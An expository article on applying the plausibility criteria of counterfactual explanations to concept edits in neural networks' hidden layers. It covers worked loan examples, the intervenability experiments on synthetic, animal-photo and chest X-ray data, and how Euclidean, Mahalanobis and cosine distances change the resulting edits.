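# Applying the plausibility criteria of counterfactual explanations to concept edits in hidden layers

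## What are counterfactual explanations and concept edits?

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated system's decision by showing a changed version of the input that would have received a different decision. A concept edit changes the numbers that a neural network computes in a hidden layer, rather than the input. The change is meant to give some human-understandable attribute a new value, and the rest of the network then computes a new output.

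The standard example of a counterfactual explanation involves a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant who is refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and learns that she would have been offered one at £45,000. She finds out how her circumstances would have had to differ, without being told how the model works. She can use this to understand the refusal, contest it, or change her circumstances before she applies again.

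*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) illustrates concept edits with a doctor who uses a chest X-ray classifier. Suppose she sees a fracture in the image, but the network's internal state indicates none. She wants to correct that one finding and see what the classifier then predicts. Her correction changes only an intermediate stage of the computation and leaves the X-ray itself unchanged.

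### Layers, hidden states, probes

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. The list of numbers that an intermediate layer produces for an input x is called the hidden state, z. The lower part of the network, h, turns x into z = h(x), and the upper part, g, turns z into the output, so the whole network is f(x) = g(h(x)).

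The numbers in z come without labels. A concept is an attribute that a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "fracture present". To find out whether z encodes a concept, researchers train a probe, a small model q that predicts the concept from z. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, usually take 100 images that show a concept and 100 that do not, record the hidden state for each, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. The probe predicts whether the concept is present from the side of the boundary on which a new z falls, and how strongly from its distance to the boundary. They drop any concept that the probe gets right less than 70% of the time on held-out images; 168 of their 170 concepts passed. In the X-ray experiments of Laguna and colleagues, the labels come from radiologists' reports.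 Of the 14 labels, "Finding/No Finding" is the output that the network has to predict, and the other 13 are the concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived a design in which the model computes one number for each named concept, then computes its output from those numbers alone. If the model grades arthritis, a radiologist can overwrite the number for "bone spur" and the model will recompute the severity. An ordinary network learns to go straight from pixels to severity. Nothing in its training ties any one number in the hidden state to bone spurs, so there is no obvious entry to overwrite.

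### The search for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues treat the loan question as a minimisation problem. Write x for the applicant's data, x' for the changed data, f(x') for the model's score and y' for the score she wants. The counterfactual is the x' that makes

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

as small as possible. The first term is a loss for missing the target, and the second is a distance from where she started. The weight λ sets the price of a miss relative to the price of a move. In practice they solve the problem for one λ, raise λ, solve again, and stop once the score is close enough to the target. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

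A linear credit score with two features is enough to see this at work (the numbers are invented). Count income in units of £10,000, and let the second feature be the number of loans that the applicant still has open:

score = 2 × income − 1 × open loans − 7

The bank approves at 0 or above. An applicant with £30,000 and two open loans scores 6 − 2 − 7 = −3. If d is the squared Euclidean distance, the best change is the vector of weights, (2, −1), multiplied by 3λ/(1 + 5λ), where 3 is the gap between her score and 0, and 5 is the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 1 the factor is 0.5, so her income rises to £40,000 and her loans fall to 1.5, but her score is −0.5 and the bank still refuses her. With λ = 10 the score is −0.06, with λ = 100 it is −0.006, and as λ grows the solution approaches £42,000 and 1.4 loans. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations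 Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive an equivalent formula, but they attach λ to the distance instead of the miss, so their λ is the inverse of this one.

A person can't have 1.4 open loans, but the choice of d comes first because the answer depends heavily on it. With absolute values instead of squares (the L1 or Manhattan distance), closing the gap takes 1.5 units through income alone, 3 units through loans alone, and something in between through any mixture. The minimum therefore puts the whole change on income, giving an income of £45,000 and the same number of loans. Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 because they wanted to be able to give people statements of this kind.

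They also divide each feature by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how far people in the data typically lie from the median. Without scaling of this kind, the answer depends on the units. If income is measured in pounds instead of tens of thousands of pounds, the Euclidean search closes the same gap by raising income by less than a tenth of a penny and removing three loans, although the applicant has only two.

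This also happens with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what changes would give each of five students an average prediction. With unscaled squared distance, race, which the data set codes as 0 or 1, took values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the results included grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling by the standard deviation brought the grade averages back into their usual range. Using L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation changed only the exam score and, for the black students, race. The changes in race showed that the prediction depended on it.

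### What makes a change acceptable

Later papers list the criteria that a counterfactual should meet. *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Röber and Birbil, 2022) lists eight. Most of the discussion concerns five of these, and each of the five can be illustrated with a change to the loan application that fails it.

Validity means that the change achieves its target. A raise to £40,000 with both loans still open gives a score of −1 and another refusal, so it is not valid. (The vocabulary is not uniform: Abid and colleagues call this property "correctness", and what they call "validity" is a kind of realism.)

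Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original under the stated distance. An income of £80,000 would get the loan, but it is poor advice for somebody who needs only £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives a similar example of a mortgage applicant who needs $10,000 more income and would not be helped by a suggestion to increase it by $50,000.

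A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features. Raising income to £40,000 and paying off one loan brings the score to exactly 0. This change is smaller in Euclidean distance than raising income alone to £45,000 (1.41 units against 1.5), but it requires the applicant to do two things instead of one. Proximity and sparsity can therefore conflict, even in a model this small.

A change is actionable if someone could make it with the means available to them. If the score also favoured younger applicants, being ten years younger might well get the applicant her loan, but this change is not actionable because she cannot become younger.

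Finally, plausibility means that the changed point resembles points that actually occur. Going from two open loans to minus one gives a score of 0 and changes only one feature, but no applicant has minus one open loans. Less obvious failures combine values that are each ordinary but never occur together. Maragno and colleagues measure plausibility by closeness to the training data, while *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) uses the likelihood of the changed point given those data.

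The last two criteria are easy to confuse. An applicant ten years younger is entirely plausible, but the woman at the counter cannot become ten years younger. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a review of work on what people can do to reverse a decision, notes that the literature largely ignores this distinction.

The other three criteria that Maragno and colleagues list are coherence, causality and diversity. Coherence means that a categorical feature must have one value, such as "renting", not a blend of two. Causality means that changes must respect cause and effect. For example, a new degree takes time, so the applicant's age must also rise. Diversity means that the applicant should get several options.

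### The data manifold

Plausibility usually comes with a geometrical picture. A photograph with a million pixels is one point in a space of a million dimensions, and almost every other point in that space looks like static. Real photographs occupy a thin region of it. Researchers call such a region the data manifold and usually assume that it has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Verma and colleagues draw a refused applicant with two routes across the decision boundary, a short one that leaves the manifold and a longer one that follows it. Both endpoints are valid. To favour the longer route they add terms to the objective of Wachter and colleagues, until it reads

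λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x') + g(x' − x) + l(x'; X)

Here g penalizes the number of changed features (it does not denote the upper part of a network), and l penalizes distance from the training data X. Actionability restricts which x' the search may consider.

The data manifold is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it. Maragno and colleagues use the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the training examples that received the desired decision, optionally with a margin around it. They acknowledge that the hull can include regions with hardly any data, and suggest clustering the examples first.

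They then add the criteria one at a time to a linear model on the German Credit data, a standard test set, which shows why a list of criteria is necessary. The applicant is 25 and wants a credit of 1,371 over 24 months. With validity, proximity and coherence only, the nearest approved application has a credit amount of −333.52. A penalty on the number of changes reduces the advice to one change, a term of 7.12 months. The actionability rules then forbid negative amounts and allow age only to rise. One of the three resulting options changes only the applicant's age, to 75.52. Only the manifold constraint removes this option. The first option then describes a believable applicant, but it changes the term, the amount, the state of the checking account, the length of employment and the applicant's property.

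### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that a model gets wrong although its true label has not changed. In well-known cases from image recognition, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can switch the predicted class. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, compares counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples using a loan application. One counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned €5,000 more and had one fewer existing loan. If she gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she owns, her altered application is an adversarial example, because her actual circumstances have not changed.

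Wachter and colleagues note that the same minimisation can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations. They call one such perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", though others have since disputed this description. Wachter and colleagues also warn that the doctored images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input.

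### Fixing the output or fixing the concepts

To find a counterfactual explanation, a user chooses an output y' and searches for an input x' with f(x') = y'. In a concept edit, the user, for example a doctor, chooses concept values c' instead. A method that borrows from counterfactual search then looks for a hidden state z' near the original state z where the probe's output q(z') equals c'. The upper part of the network computes the final output g(z') from z', so the user does not choose this output.

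Some work combines counterfactual explanations with concept edits. Abid and colleagues edit hidden states, but they choose the output first and search for the edit that produces it. They take an image of a zebra that a network has labelled as an African hunting dog, and search for the amounts of *stripes* or *polka dots* that would change the label to "zebra". The doctor instead chooses which concept to change and looks at how the output responds.

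The loan applicant learns from the change to her application, because the search fixed the new decision in advance. She can inspect that change and see that a credit amount of −333.52 is impossible. The doctor already knows her correction, so she learns from the output, which may not change. In the chest X-ray tests of Laguna and colleagues, editing ordinary networks towards the correct findings did not usefully improve their predictions until the researchers had fine-tuned the networks for the purpose. The doctor also cannot check the edit the way the applicant checks her advice, because the difference between z and z' is a list of shifts in unlabelled numbers, and she could not tell which shifts are implausible.

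## How does a concept edit reuse the counterfactual search?

Laguna and colleagues reuse the objective that Wachter and colleagues wrote for loan applications. They replace the applicant's data with the hidden state z and the credit score with the probe's output q(z).

### The three steps

The first step is to train the probe on a fairly small set of inputs with concept labels. The larger set used to train the network needs no concept labels. One probe predicts all the concepts. In the main experiments it is linear, so each concept has a vector of weights w, and a function turns the score w · z (plus a constant) into a probability.

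The second step is the edit. Ideally the edited state z' would be the nearest one at which q(z') equals the doctor's chosen values c' exactly. Laguna and colleagues relax this and minimise

λ · L(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')

where L is a loss that grows as the probe's reading departs from c', and d is the Euclidean distance. The search starts at z' = z and moves in small steps down the slope of this objective until z' almost stops changing or the search reaches a limit on the number of steps. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed.

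The target c' needs a value for every concept, so Laguna and colleagues use the probe's own predictions for those on which the doctor has no opinion. If she corrects only "fracture" to 1, and the probe gave pneumonia a probability of 0.3, then c' contains 1 for fracture and 0.3 for pneumonia. Pneumonia has no influence on the search at the start, because its prediction already matches the target. Once the fracture correction begins to shift that prediction, the loss penalizes the shift. The search therefore favors keeping the predictions for all other concepts unchanged, even where a change in one finding ought to make another more likely.

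In the third step the upper layers compute g(z'), and the doctor sees the new output. Laguna and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a grizzly bear that a network has labelled "otter". The user corrects a few concepts, such as "fierce" and "timid", and the label changes to "grizzly bear". In another example the network labels the grizzly correctly, and the user's edits change the label to "polar bear". The procedure is the same whether or not c' is true of the image.

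### How far a given λ moves the state

With one concept, a linear probe and squared losses, a short calculation gives the edit. Let r be the missing probe score, that is, how far the score at z falls short of the target, and let δ = z' − z. The search minimises

λ · (r − w · δ)² + |δ|²

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without changing the score, so the best δ is a multiple of w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

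δ = λ r w / (1 + λ|w|²)

This is the formula from the loan example, with r in place of the gap of 3 and |w|² in place of 5. The edit closes a share λ|w|² / (1 + λ|w|²) of the gap. If |w|² = 4 and r = 2, then λ = 0.2 closes 44% of the gap, λ = 0.8 closes 76% and λ = 3.2 closes 93%. Closing the whole gap would take an edit of length 1, so the three edits have lengths 0.44, 0.76 and 0.93.

Wachter and colleagues keep raising λ, but Laguna and colleagues fix it at 0.8 for their main experiments, a value they chose to represent an average case and did not tune. With this λ, the edited state in the worked example would still lack about a quarter of the correction. The missing fraction also depends on |w|², so the same λ can make most of the correction for one concept and little of it for another.

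In the formula, λ sets how far z' moves along w but doesn't change the direction. If w points away from the states that the network naturally produces, a smaller λ shortens the step, but z' still moves away from those states.

Adding a second concept shows what holding it still costs. Suppose that the weight vector for pneumonia is as long as the one for fracture and that the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. With λ = 0.8 and no target for pneumonia, the fracture edit would raise the pneumonia score by 0.91. Including pneumonia at its predicted value cuts this to 0.28, but the edit now closes only 70% of the fracture gap instead of 76%. It also turns slightly away from the fracture vector. (All these numbers are invented.)

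Laguna and colleagues use cross-entropy as the concept loss. When the target is 1, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives the concept. Since p can approach 1 but never reach it, no finite edit reduces the loss to zero, and a larger λ always pushes the edit further. The percentages above illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates for their networks.

### Intervenability

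A successful edit of this kind changes the probe's reading, but the doctor wants to know whether it improves the prediction. Laguna and colleagues define a measure of this, which they call intervenability. For an input x with true label y, it is the average of

L(f(x), y) − L(g(z'), y)

where L is now the loss on the final prediction. The average runs over the data and over the concept values that users might supply. Suppose that a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and that an edit raises it to 0.9. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11, which is a gain of about 0.4. If the edits change nothing, intervenability is zero, and if they make predictions worse, it is negative.

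In the experiments, a program replaces the doctor. It picks some concepts at random, sets them to their true values and leaves the rest at the probe's predictions. A second strategy favours concepts that the probe predicts with low confidence. It raised accuracy faster than random selection on photographs of animals, but made no difference on synthetic data, where all concepts are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

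A low score can have harmless causes. If the concepts have nothing to do with the label, a good network should ignore them. If the hidden state already encodes the concepts almost perfectly, supplying their correct values adds nothing new. Laguna and colleagues make both points and warn that if the probe cannot predict the concepts accurately, the edits are likely to be spurious and may do harm.

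Because the measure is differentiable, they can also train a network to score well on it. In the version they test, they set a random half of the concepts to their true values, run the search, and adjust the upper layers so that g(z') predicts the true label. Because the lower layers and the probe do not change, each input has the same z and each correction leads to the same z' before and after fine-tuning, so only the upper layers' response differs.

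### What the experiments found

Laguna and colleagues mainly compared an ordinary network, the same network after fine-tuning, and a concept bottleneck model. They ran each experiment ten times and plotted the accuracy of the final prediction against the number of corrected concepts.

The synthetic data have 50,000 cases with 1,500 features and 30 concepts. In the simpler version, the label depends on the features only through these concepts. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) contains 37,322 photographs of 50 species with 85 attributes, and every image of a species has the same attributes. MIMIC-CXR is a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. One image per patient was kept, 54,276 in all.

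The table gives accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing).

| Data | Probe's AUROC on the concepts | Network's AUROC without edits, before and after fine-tuning | Effect of correct concepts on the ordinary network | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (simpler version) | 0.716 | 0.686, 0.695 | Helped, but much less than in a bottleneck model | Comparable to a bottleneck model |
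| AwA2 | 0.991 | 0.996, 0.996 | Helped | Better than a bottleneck model |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.743 | 0.789, 0.808 | No useful gain | Better than a bottleneck model |

AwA2 is an easy test because its attributes are defined for each species, so supplying the correct ones nearly identifies the species. In a harder version of the synthetic data, 90 further attributes influence the label but are not among the concepts. The ordinary network did better there than the bottleneck model, which has to predict from the incomplete list of concepts. Fine-tuning made the edits more effective and preserved this advantage.

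The X-ray result is the most informative. Correct concepts did not help the ordinary network, although they should have helped a great deal, since an X-ray that shows a fracture or pneumonia has a finding almost by definition. The result was the same on CheXpert, a second collection of chest X-rays.

A weak probe is one possible reason, although the X-ray probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the synthetic probe, and edits through the synthetic probe did help. The X-ray probe's area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to rare concepts, was only 0.170, against 0.710 for the synthetic probe. These two figures are hard to compare because each synthetic concept is present in about half the cases by construction.

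Laguna and colleagues suggest another reason, that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts. A probe can find a concept that the rest of the network does not use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties of probing, because probes detect correlations rather than causes. In an experiment on language models in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), disabling components that contributed only to the probe's score changed the model's output in 0% of cases in three of four comparisons, and in 25% in the fourth. Disabling components that contributed only to the output changed the output every time but barely changed the probe's score. If the X-ray network is organised in a similar way, an edit could produce the intended probe output without changing the diagnosis. A third possibility is that the edits produced states that the upper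 layers could not process properly.

Fine-tuning removed the problem, whatever its cause. It also improved the X-ray network's predictions without edits and brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. Extra training on the labelled set does not explain the gain, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same set, training the network to predict the concepts as well and feeding them in as extra inputs, left the unedited AUROC at 0.785 and 0.773.

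The success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the probe had found the network's own representation of a fracture. If each correction had pushed z in an arbitrary direction instead of the one the probe found, the upper layers could still have learned during fine-tuning that a push in a particular direction means "fracture". The correction would then simply pass the true label to the output. A run with arbitrary directions would help to separate the two explanations. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a related control for a bottleneck model, shuffling which concept label goes with which number while keeping the count of positive concepts per image the same.

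### λ and plausibility

Laguna and colleagues repeated the edits on ordinary networks with λ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. On both the synthetic data and AwA2, a higher λ made the corrections more effective. They expected this, because the program always supplied the true concept values, so a higher λ always pushed the edit harder towards the truth. If a doctor were wrong about the fracture, a higher λ would push the edit harder towards her mistake. A nonlinear probe also worked better than a linear one on both data sets.

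They made one check on whether the edited states remain plausible. For one batch of synthetic cases, they plotted the states before and after editing along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the states vary most. The edited states mostly stayed close to the originals at λ = 0.2, but at λ = 0.4 they shifted visibly and many lay outside the main cloud.

The main experiments use λ = 0.8, but the paper includes no such plot for that value. Since a higher λ weakens the pull back towards z, the shift at 0.8 was probably at least as large on these data. The check therefore gives some reason to think the standard setting produces unnatural states, and it shows that the distance term alone did not prevent them even at λ = 0.4.

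The reassuring result at λ = 0.2 is much weaker evidence, because the plot shows only two combinations of the 256 numbers in the edited layer. An edited state that falls outside the natural states in the plot is also outside them in the full layer, but one that falls among them in the plot could still have left them along a direction that the plot does not show, such as one in which the natural states hardly vary.

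The check also covers only synthetic data, not photographs or the X-ray networks in which the edits failed. It doesn't measure harm either. Predictions on the synthetic data improved as λ rose, even though the edited states moved away from the natural ones.

Laguna and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants plausible states should tune λ accordingly. But lowering λ weakens the correction. In the worked example, going from λ = 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the correction from 76% to 44% of the gap. In their experiments, the lowest λ gave the smallest improvement, though corrections at 0.2 still helped on AwA2. Moreover, λ controls only how much of the correction to give up, and a different edit that produces the same probe output might have been more natural.

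### What later methods changed

Methods from 2025 and 2026 replace different parts of this procedure, often for purposes other than correcting a classifier. Some drop the search. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) shifts an image classifier's hidden state along a concept's direction, or removes the state's component along that direction, to test whether an explanation includes the concepts that matter. *Why Fake?* (2026) applies similar shifts to a detector of faked face images, partly to correct its misclassifications.

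*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gradient of a probe but removes the distance term. To make a language model answer in a chosen tone or debating style, the researchers train one nonlinear probe to recognise all the tones or styles in a set. An edit moves the hidden state one or more steps along the gradient of the probe's scores. The first step of Laguna and colleagues' search goes in the same kind of direction, because the distance is still zero at that point. In later steps, their distance term pulls z' back, whereas in *Beyond Linear Steering* only the size and number of steps limit the edit.

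Oozeer and colleagues set the step size with a binary search that tries twelve values. A second language model rates how coherent the text is at each value, and they keep the largest step that passes. This replaces closeness in the hidden layer with a test of the output, which is easier to interpret but cannot show whether the hidden state is natural.

They measured success with a validation probe on the final layer, trained on separate data and never used to make the edits. By this measure, their method beat or tied with two established ones. They then took 15 cases in which the probe measured the largest differences between their method and one of the others, and had a language model compare the texts. Its judgment matched the probe's result in 10 of them. This is modest support, because these were the cases where a difference should be easiest to see.

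In the worked formula, the strength of an edit depends on the input through r. A state that already has the desired score gets no edit, and a state far from that score gets a large edit. Many methods for steering language models instead add the same vector at the same strength every time. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) keep the direction fixed but vary the strength with the context. They report consistently better results than with a fixed strength.

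In bottleneck models, at least, editing one concept can now also change the others. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) add a small module to a trained model to estimate how the concepts vary together. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others to their expected values given the correction. For example, if two concept scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, raising one by 2 raises the expected value of the other by 1.2, whereas the search described above would keep that change as close to zero as possible.

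Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. Accuracy over the whole course of corrections, summarised as a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.955 to 0.968. The gain is small and comes from a single data set. In an ordinary network, the same rule could supply more realistic values for c' before the search begins.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) change the direction of the edit, which λ cannot do. They aim to erase a concept from a hidden state so that no probe can recover it, rather than give it a new value, but they also start from the gradient of a probe. They find the natural activations nearest to the current state and the main directions in which these neighbours differ. Then they keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, and give more weight to the directions in which the neighbours vary most. If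 the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the neighbours vary only along the first axis, the step follows the first axis alone.

They also limit each step to a fraction of the state's average distance to those neighbours, so a state can move further per step in a sparse region than in a crowded one. After each step they look up the neighbours again, searching only unedited states so that earlier edits do not distort the estimate of what is natural.

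## What counts as a small edit in a hidden layer?

Laguna and colleagues search for the edited state nearest to z in Euclidean distance. In the loan example, changing the unit of income from tens of thousands of pounds to pounds was enough to make Euclidean distance produce absurd advice.

The designer of a loan counterfactual can fix this because she knows what the features are. She can divide each feature's change by that feature's spread in the data, as Wachter and colleagues do, so that a feature which varies a lot among applicants may also vary a lot in the counterfactual. They call this a sensible first choice and expect others to refine it for the person and the task. One refinement is to choose the weights by hand to reflect how hard each change is for the applicant. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes the general form, a Manhattan distance with a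 separate weight for each feature. Suppose the applicant finds it four times as hard to earn another £10,000 as to pay off a loan. Each point of score then adds 2 to the distance if she gains it through income and 1 if she gains it through loans, so the nearest counterfactual has her pay off both loans and raise her income to £35,000. With equal weights, it had her leave the loans alone and earn £45,000.

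Nobody can weight changes to a hidden state by how hard they are to make, because its individual numbers have no units and changing them takes no one any effort. A researcher could instead scale each number by how much it varies across inputs, but this does not always give an edit a single well-defined size. The network could have computed exactly the same outputs from a different set of hidden numbers, and the same edit could have a different size in that set even after scaling.

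### The same network with different numbers

Suppose the operations just before and just after z are both linear, and the second computes Mz for some matrix M. For any invertible matrix A, we can change the weights below z so that they produce Az instead, and replace M with MA⁻¹. Since MA⁻¹Az = Mz, every later value in the network, including the output, stays the same for every input. If we also change the probe's weights from w to A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A, times w), it gives the same reading as before, because (A⁻ᵀw) · (Az) = w · z.

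The nearest edit does change. In the new numbers, the Euclidean search moves along the new probe weights, A⁻ᵀw. Multiplying by A⁻¹ translates this step back into the old numbers, where its direction is

A⁻¹A⁻ᵀw = (AᵀA)⁻¹w

If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity and the direction is still w. Most other choices of A turn it.

Take w = (1, 1) and a probe score that falls short by 2. The nearest edit that closes the gap is (1, 1). Now rewrite the network so that the second hidden number is twice as large and the next layer halves its weight on it. The nearest edit, in the old numbers, becomes (1.6, 0.4). If the output is three times the first number minus the second, the first edit raises it by 2 and the second by 4.4. A doctor could make the same correction in two networks that agree on every X-ray and see two different responses. Even λ means something different in each. With the squared losses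 of the earlier worked example, λ = 0.8 closes 62% of the gap in the first network and 50% in the second. (These numbers are invented.)

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace the problem to a confusion between two kinds of object. When an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the hidden layer, a displacement v, such as an edit, becomes Av, while a vector of probe weights w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Software stores both as lists of the same length, so it is easy to add probe weights to a hidden state as if they were a displacement. This assumes a particular measure of distance, which usually goes unstated.

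Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular network and that distances between its hidden states are facts about it, but they argue that these facts should be taken to apply only to that training run until somebody shows that they hold across others. The doctor has only one classifier, so she may not care about other training runs. She still has no reason to think that Euclidean distance between the numbers this classifier happens to use is the right measure of a small correction.

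### What the nonlinearities rule out

Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each number, which greatly limits the choice of A. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out when applying A before the nonlinearity has the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible A qualifies. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, A can only reorder the numbers. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, A can reorder the numbers and multiply each by a positive constant, because doubling a number before ReLU doubles the result.

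They also tested this on small image classifiers. They transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The networks lost much less accuracy after a reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

Reordering the numbers doesn't affect Euclidean distance, so this ambiguity disappears in a sigmoid layer. It remains in a ReLU layer, where doubling the second number, as in the example above, is a permitted change. Dividing each number by its spread, as with loan applications, solves the problem. Doubling a hidden number also doubles its spread, so the resulting distance is the same in both networks. The standard deviation is a safer measure of spread here than the median absolute deviation, which is zero for any ReLU unit that is inactive on more than half of the inputs.

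Some parts of modern networks allow far more freedom to change the weights without changing the output. A language model's attention layers compute query and key vectors and use only their dot products, so multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change the result of ordinary attention. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different keys for two sets of weights that compute the same function. This freedom does not extend to the residual stream, the running sum that the layers read from and write to, where many steering methods make their edits.

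### Scaling by the covariance

Where A can mix the numbers, scaling them one at a time is not enough, because the axes themselves are arbitrary. The covariance matrix Σ of the natural activations also records how the numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis length of an edit δ is

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

which counts the step in standard deviations along the directions in which the states actually vary. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists it among the distances already in use for counterfactual inputs.

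To find the nearest edit, minimise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ subject to w · δ = r, where r is again the missing probe score. At the minimum, Σ⁻¹δ must be a multiple of w, so δ is a multiple of Σw. The constraint fixes the multiple:

δ = r Σw / (wᵀΣw)

If the covariance Σ is the identity, the edit along Σw, where w is the probe's weights, is the Euclidean edit. If an invertible matrix A changes the layer's coordinates, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ and the probe weights become A⁻ᵀw, so Σw becomes AΣw. This is the same displacement in the new coordinates, so the edit doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

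A linear discriminant probe, which is a common type, has weights w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean states with and without the concept and Σ is the covariance within each group. The nearest edit in Mahalanobis distance moves the state along Σw, which for this probe equals m₁ − m₀, the direction from the mean state without the concept to the mean state with it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two edits can differ. Suppose the first hidden number has variance 1, the second has variance 100, and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(1, 100). If the difference of means is (1, 10), the probe weights are (1, 0.1), and moving by the whole difference of means raises the probe score by 2. The table compares this edit with the Euclidean edit that raises the score by the same amount.

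| Edit | Change to the two numbers | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the probe weights | (1.98, 0.20) | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| Along the difference of means | (1, 10) | 10.05 | 1.41 |

The Euclidean edit is one-fifth as long as the difference of means in Euclidean distance, but longer in Mahalanobis distance. It moves the first number by almost two standard deviations and the second by a fiftieth of one, whereas states that really have the concept are, on average, one standard deviation higher on both. If the upper layers mainly use the second number to detect the concept, the Euclidean edit gives them 2% of the usual signal, even though the probe's output indicates complete success. A similar problem could have contributed to the failure of the X-ray edits, though Laguna and colleagues tested only Euclidean and cosine distance.

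The probe weights and the difference of means point in different directions because the probe weights give the best direction for detecting the concept, while the difference of means gives the direction in which the state moves when the concept changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls these directions the filter and the pattern, respectively, following Haufe and colleagues (2014). The filter gives little weight to numbers that also vary for other reasons, even if the concept changes them a great deal. In the example, the second number carries most of the change but is so noisy that the probe gives it almost no weight. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) recommends patterns as concept directions for image classifiers and notes that rescaling the features does not distort them as it does a classifier's weights.

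Researchers have long steered language models with the difference of means, which they compute by averaging the hidden states of texts with and without some property and subtracting one average from the other. They then add this difference to new states. Yao and colleagues point out that computing it requires no distance, so the choice of numbers cannot affect its direction. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers affine rules (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that edit only one group's states so that their mean matches another group's. It shows that the rule that moves these states least, in average squared distance, adds the difference of means to each. So a common steering method already makes the edit that Mahalanobis proximity recommends for a linear discriminant probe.

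Laguna and colleagues train their linear probe by minimising cross-entropy, so Σw is guaranteed to match the difference of means only under further assumptions, such as the two groups having normal distributions with the same covariance. Σ is also hard to estimate, because even a layer of 256 numbers has 32,896 distinct variances and covariances. If the sample shows no variation in some direction, Σ⁻¹ does not exist, and the distance effectively rules out any movement in that direction. Σ also describes only a single ellipsoidal cloud, whereas *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats each steering method as a choice of geometry and replaces the straight step with a curved path.

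Others have proposed an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that later work weakened the evidence from early measurements that seemed to confirm that this geometry captures how language models organise concepts, because even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions.

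### Cosine distance

In an appendix, Laguna and colleagues repeat their experiments with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between z and z'. On the synthetic data and the animal photographs, edits to the ordinary network helped visibly less than with Euclidean distance, and on the photographs they slightly lowered the AUROC. After fine-tuning, edits were as effective as with Euclidean distance. Laguna and colleagues conclude that the procedure is sensitive to the distance, and suggest choosing one that suits the network's hidden space.

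Cosine distance ignores length. Moving from (3, 4) to (30, 40) gives a cosine distance of zero, although the upper layers may never have received a state ten times as long. Cosine distance also has a maximum of 2, while Euclidean distance has none, so the same λ weights closeness to z differently against the probe's reading. The weaker results could therefore come from the size of the edits as well as their direction, and the experiment does not separate the two.

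Success after fine-tuning does not show which distance suits the original network, because the upper layers can learn to respond to either kind of edit.

### MidSteer and the smallest rule for all states

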